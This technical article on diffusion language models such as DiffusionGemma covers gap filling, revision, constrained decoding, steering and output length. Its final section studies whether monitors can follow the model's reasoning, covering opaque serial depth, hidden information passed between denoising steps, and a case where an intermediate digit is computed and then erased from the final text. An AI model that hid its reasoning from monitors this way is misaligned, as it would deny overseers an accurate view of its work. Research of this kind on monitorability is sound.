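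AR models usually learn to fill gaps by training on documents with one piece cut out. They read the text before and after the gap, then write the missing part. This works much less well with several gaps. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) removed random pieces of C++ programs and had AR models fill them in. With one gap, 88.2% of the programs completed by StarCoder2 7B had valid syntax and 53.8% passed their tests. With three gaps, the figures were 24.5% and 7.5%. The paper didn't test diffusion models on the same task, so the result doesn't show how much better they would do.

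When a diffusion model fills a gap, the number of noisy positions limits how much text it can insert. Kuleshov and colleagues describe two methods, Edit Flows and FlexMDM, that build a text through insertions, deletions and substitutions, so it can grow or shrink. Block diffusion also limits which later words can influence the gap. In DiffusionGemma, they must be in the same 256-token canvas or in the prompt.

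DiffusionGemma can avoid both limits by rewriting the whole passage. In one example from Google DeepMind, the prompt contained a Python function that returned an empty list because it had already used up its sequence of even numbers by counting them. DiffusionGemma wrote the corrected function in three steps, since most of it was copied from the prompt.

### Revising and planning

In the earlier arithmetic example, DiffusionGemma put its answer before its working and changed it from −1 to −15 and then to −25. Google DeepMind gives a second example, about a frog crossing a 25-foot pond in 5-foot hops. The lily pad at 20 feet sends the frog back to 5 feet, so it can never reach the far side. Gemma 4, which writes from left to right, began with "Yes" and then explained why the crossing was impossible. DiffusionGemma also favoured "Yes" at first but changed it to "No", and finished in six steps.

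Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning. At step 4 the model's best guess was 9. Over the next three steps it worked out the square roots of the two endpoints and changed the answer to 8. (The answer 9 would be right if 400, itself a square, counted.)

The researchers also saw revision fail when the model "locked in" an early answer before its reasoning had settled. This often happened when a correction would have shifted all the later tokens by one position, for example when a one-digit answer should have had two digits. They suggest that the model can correct itself only while it is still uncertain about the answer.

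The model also can't revise a canvas after the software commits it. DiffusionGemma's average answer with reasoning fills about 16 canvases, so the model can't fix a mistake in the first while writing the second. It can only correct the mistake in later text, as an autoregressive model would.

On Sudoku, a test of planning, the fine-tuning described earlier raised DiffusionGemma's accuracy from 0% to 84%. Training all the weights raised it slightly more, to over 85% on 4,096 unseen puzzles. The rise from 0% overstates the gain in planning ability. In the example Google DeepMind shows, the model before fine-tuning ignored an instruction to print only the finished grid, began a faulty grid in its reasoning and never gave an answer. The developers didn't train Gemma 4 on the same puzzles, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of diffusion. The earlier comparison, in which Dream far outscored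 Qwen3-8B on Sudoku, is better evidence that filling a grid in any order helps.

### Enforcing a fixed format

Programs that read a model's output often need it in an exact format, such as JSON with particular fields. AR services enforce this with constrained decoding, which turns the format into a set of rules and, before each token is chosen, sets the probability of every token that would break a rule to zero. If a field called "age" must hold a whole number, the model can't start its value with a letter.

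This method relies on having a complete text up to the current position. A diffusion model may place a closing bracket while the words before it are still blank, so the software has to check whether the blanks can be filled in a way that makes the text valid. Banning tokens separately at each position can still allow invalid text. If the format allows only "New York" or "Los Angeles", the model could write "New Angeles", because each word is allowed in its position.

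For simple formats, the software can sample a whole valid block at once. It describes the format as a finite automaton, a set of states and rules for moving between them as each token arrives. Suppose the model gives "New" and "York" 80% each, and "Los" and "Angeles" 20% each. Multiplying the probabilities gives New York 64%, Los Angeles 4% and the invalid pairs 32%. The software discards the invalid pairs and rescales the rest, so New York rises to 94% and Los Angeles to 6%. The output is always valid, but New York appears more often than the 80% it should, because the model predicted the two words independently. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) describes a way to do this sampling at every denoising step with little overhead.

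A finite automaton can't keep track of brackets nested to any depth, so most programming languages need a context-free grammar, whose rules can contain one another. Mündler and colleagues built the first method of this kind for diffusion models:

1. The model proposes a token for a blank position.
2. The software builds an automaton that accepts any text containing the settled pieces in the right order, with anything at all in the gaps.
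3. It checks whether any such text also satisfies the grammar. If none does, it rejects the token and the model proposes another.
4. After 100 rejections, the software fills the gaps with an arbitrary valid completion.

Without constraints, 77.6% of LLaDA's JSON answers and 13.3% of its C++ programs were valid. The first three steps raised these figures to 88.8% and 36.1%, and the arbitrary completions raised them to 100% and 99.7%. But the completions raised the share of correct C++ programs only from 5.0% to 5.3%, and the share of correct JSON answers stayed at 49.3%.

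Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lookahead-Then-Verify* that the method also treats every gap as if it could hold any number of tokens. For example, the brackets after "for" in C++ usually need two semicolons. If the model proposes a closing bracket that leaves one blank between the brackets, the method accepts it, although no single token can complete the loop.

Zhang and colleagues use the model's predictions to avoid such dead ends. When the model proposes a token, the software fills the blanks before it in ten different ways, drawing from the probabilities that the last pass produced. An ordinary left-to-right parser then checks each version, and the software accepts the token if at least one passes. In a trial on partial programs known to be valid, the ten draws included a valid version more than 97% of the time. After five failed proposals in a row, the software restores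 the last version that passed.

The table gives their results for LLaDA 8B, in percent. It includes a simple alternative that forces the model to write from left to right, so that ordinary constrained decoding works:

| Method | Valid JSON | Correct JSON | Valid C++ | Correct C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 85.4 | 46.9 | 74.2 | 16.3 |
| Forced left to right | 94.9 | 52.9 | 66.3 | 15.7 |
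| Mündler and colleagues | 94.8 | 52.1 | 86.1 | 17.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 99.5 | 55.0 | 90.9 | 19.5 |

Forcing left-to-right order produced worse C++ than using no constraint. In one case, Dream repeated the same statement until it ran out of space. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to disrupting the model's normal writing order.

LLaDA's unconstrained C++ was valid 74.2% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' tests but only 13.3% of the time in Mündler and colleagues' earlier ones. Mündler and colleagues used 32 denoising steps for 256 tokens, while Zhang and colleagues used 128. Each group also wrote its own grammars, which may explain some of the gap, but the results suggest that a model makes more syntax errors, and needs constraints more, when it generates text in fewer steps.

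Mündler and colleagues report a median overhead of 0.1 seconds per answer, and Zhang and colleagues call theirs "negligible". These overheads are small compared with the time an older diffusion model takes, but DiffusionGemma writes a full block in about 0.18 seconds, and adding 0.1 seconds to that would cut its speed by more than a third. Both groups tested only masked models, and a method for DiffusionGemma would also have to handle tokens that change after the software has accepted them.

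Researchers have also constrained models that add noise to lists of numbers instead of tokens. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) reports a method whose output matched the required format more often, across 70 JSON formats, than that of LLaDA with an automaton-based constraint. However, the method was less likely to produce a passing answer within ten tries.

Constrained decoding can also fail for AR models. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All three rejected a format for extracting data from résumés, although ordinary prompting with that format gave valid output in 26 of 42 attempts. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that enforcing a format on small models replaced many invalid outputs with valid but wrong ones, which are harder for a program to catch.

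Rigid formats make diffusion faster, even without constraints. Google DeepMind asked DiffusionGemma to extract a person's name, age, hobbies and student status as JSON. The first pass was nearly right, with an average confidence of 83%, but contained errors such as "bakingaking". The second pass fixed them and completed the answer. An AR model would have needed a pass for every token, including the brackets and field names. Google DeepMind chose this example, and longer or less predictable JSON may take more steps.

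### Steering towards a chosen property

Guidance shifts a model's probabilities towards text with a chosen property, such as a polite tone. Kuleshov and colleagues describe two forms. Classifier-based guidance uses a second model that estimates how likely a draft is to have the property:

log p(next draft, guided) = γ × log p(property | drafts) + log p(next draft | current draft) + constant

Classifier-free guidance uses one network that has learned to predict text both with and without being told the property:

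log p(next draft, guided) = γ × log p(next draft | current draft, property) + (1 − γ) × log p(next draft | current draft) + constant

The strength γ sets how strongly guidance shifts the probabilities toward the instruction, and the constant makes them add up to 1. Suppose the network gives "please" a 20% chance without an instruction to be polite and 40% with one, and "now" is the only alternative. Classifier-free guidance with γ = 1 leaves "please" at 40%, and γ = 2 raises it to 64%. A high γ can make the text unnatural. Guidance suits models that can revise their tokens, because it acts on the whole draft at every step.

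According to Kuleshov and colleagues, diffusion models tend to balance natural output with the desired property better than autoregressive models do. Their main examples are molecules, proteins and DNA, so there is less evidence for ordinary text.

Another way to steer a language model is to change its internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports a test with 11 concepts, including happiness. The researchers measured the average difference in activations between texts with and without each concept, then added or subtracted it while the model wrote. A judge who didn't know which text was which tried to pick the one steered towards the concept. Differences measured in Gemma 4 largely worked for steering DiffusionGemma too, though the test doesn't show that steering works better in the diffusion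 model.

### Length, temperature, streaming and stopping

**Length.** DiffusionGemma often settles the length of a short reply before its wording. When Engels and colleagues asked for a two-sentence explanation of photosynthesis, the first step already predicted padding at every position beyond 55, and the final reply had 50 tokens. They estimated the length by adding up the probability that each position holds real text:

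expected length = Σ (1 − probability of padding at position i)

Across prompts that asked for different numbers of sentences, this estimate of the output's length was close after one step and almost exact after three. An application could use it to reserve space on a screen. The estimate doesn't let the user set the length, and neither DiffusionGemma nor Gemma 4 has a setting that limits how long the model reasons.

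In an autoregressive model, temperature affects which tokens the model picks but not the time per token. In DiffusionGemma it also affects speed, because the software measures entropy after applying the temperature. A higher temperature spreads out the probabilities, so the software accepts fewer tokens at each step and the block takes longer to pass the stopping test.

vLLM streams a block of text only after it is committed. An application could show drafts of the block sooner, but readers would see words change, including the answer itself. Software that reads text aloud or carries out the model's commands would still have to wait for the final version.

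An operator can lower the limit of 48 denoising steps to get faster but rougher text. Raising the limit improves the released model's output little. Loosening the entropy threshold would also end blocks earlier, but the model would be more likely to commit text it would otherwise have revised.

### Can people follow the reasoning?

Developers often check a reasoning model by reading the reasoning it writes before its answer, or by having another model search that reasoning for signs of cheating or harmful plans. This works for AR models partly because they usually have to write out the intermediate steps of a long calculation as readable text. DiffusionGemma can make 48 passes before it commits a block, and between passes it carries over both the draft tokens and a list of numbers for each position (self-conditioning).

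Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much unseen calculation this allows, using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, a model can perform without producing anything a person can read. This depth is at most 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B. For DiffusionGemma, the limit is 608,016 (28.6 times as high) if the information passed between steps is unreadable, but 23,571 (1.1 times as high) if it is readable. The larger figure assumes all 48 steps, and a typical block would have about a third of that depth.

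The researchers then tested whether the information is readable by rebuilding the list of numbers at each position from only the most likely tokens. Keeping the top eight tokens at each position, or all tokens with a probability above 3%, left scores in mathematics, programming and science unchanged. On 800 prompts from real chats, more than 85% of the tokens above 3% matched or resembled the final text at or near the same position, even in the first steps, so they were mostly guesses at the coming words. In later steps, many of the top eight tokens didn't fit this pattern because one token had almost all the probability and the other seven were close to arbitrary.

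In the same paper, scores fell when the researchers kept fewer than eight tokens at each position. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* attributes most of that loss to repetitive loops. The model did well even with only the top token when it had up to 96 steps, a higher temperature and a stricter entropy budget.

The post also describes rare cases in which the other tokens mattered. The researchers asked DiffusionGemma to pick a letter and write the one three places later, and it chose G and J. When they added some probability for H during denoising, while keeping G the most likely, the second answer changed from J to K one denoising step later. The model could also shift several letters at once, but the researchers found no such effect for multiplication. The hidden information was a readable mixture of letters, so they didn't regard it as opaque reasoning.

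To see whether monitoring works in practice, Engels and colleagues gave both models tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In some, a change to the prompt affected the model's behaviour, and a monitor had to detect that influence from the model's text. In others, the monitor had to find evidence of a step that every correct solution needs. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same, although DiffusionGemma's reasoning was shorter, which usually makes monitoring harder. The researchers left out tests where they couldn't compare the models, including a misbehaviour test in which DiffusionGemma never misbehaved.

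The main weakness of this evidence is that the answers ran over many canvases, and DiffusionGemma reasons much like an AR model from one canvas to the next. Nobody has yet tested whether monitoring works as well when all the reasoning fits in one canvas.

Within a canvas, the final text may not show how the model reached it. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma for a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, with "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs, the model wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor would need the drafts to see that step.

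The model may also settle on an answer before it settles on the written reasoning. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* reports that this often happened on easy problems, where replacing parts of the reasoning with random tokens rarely changed the answer. On harder problems, the answer tended to settle later and depended more on the reasoning. Reading the intermediate drafts can reveal which settled first, which can't be seen in an AR model's finished text.

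Engels and colleagues warn that a monitor that reads the drafts would need much longer, more expensive prompts, and they haven't built one for everyday use. DiffusionGemma's design ties the information passed between steps to its vocabulary. A model with larger canvases, or one that passed other kinds of vectors between steps, could be much harder to follow.
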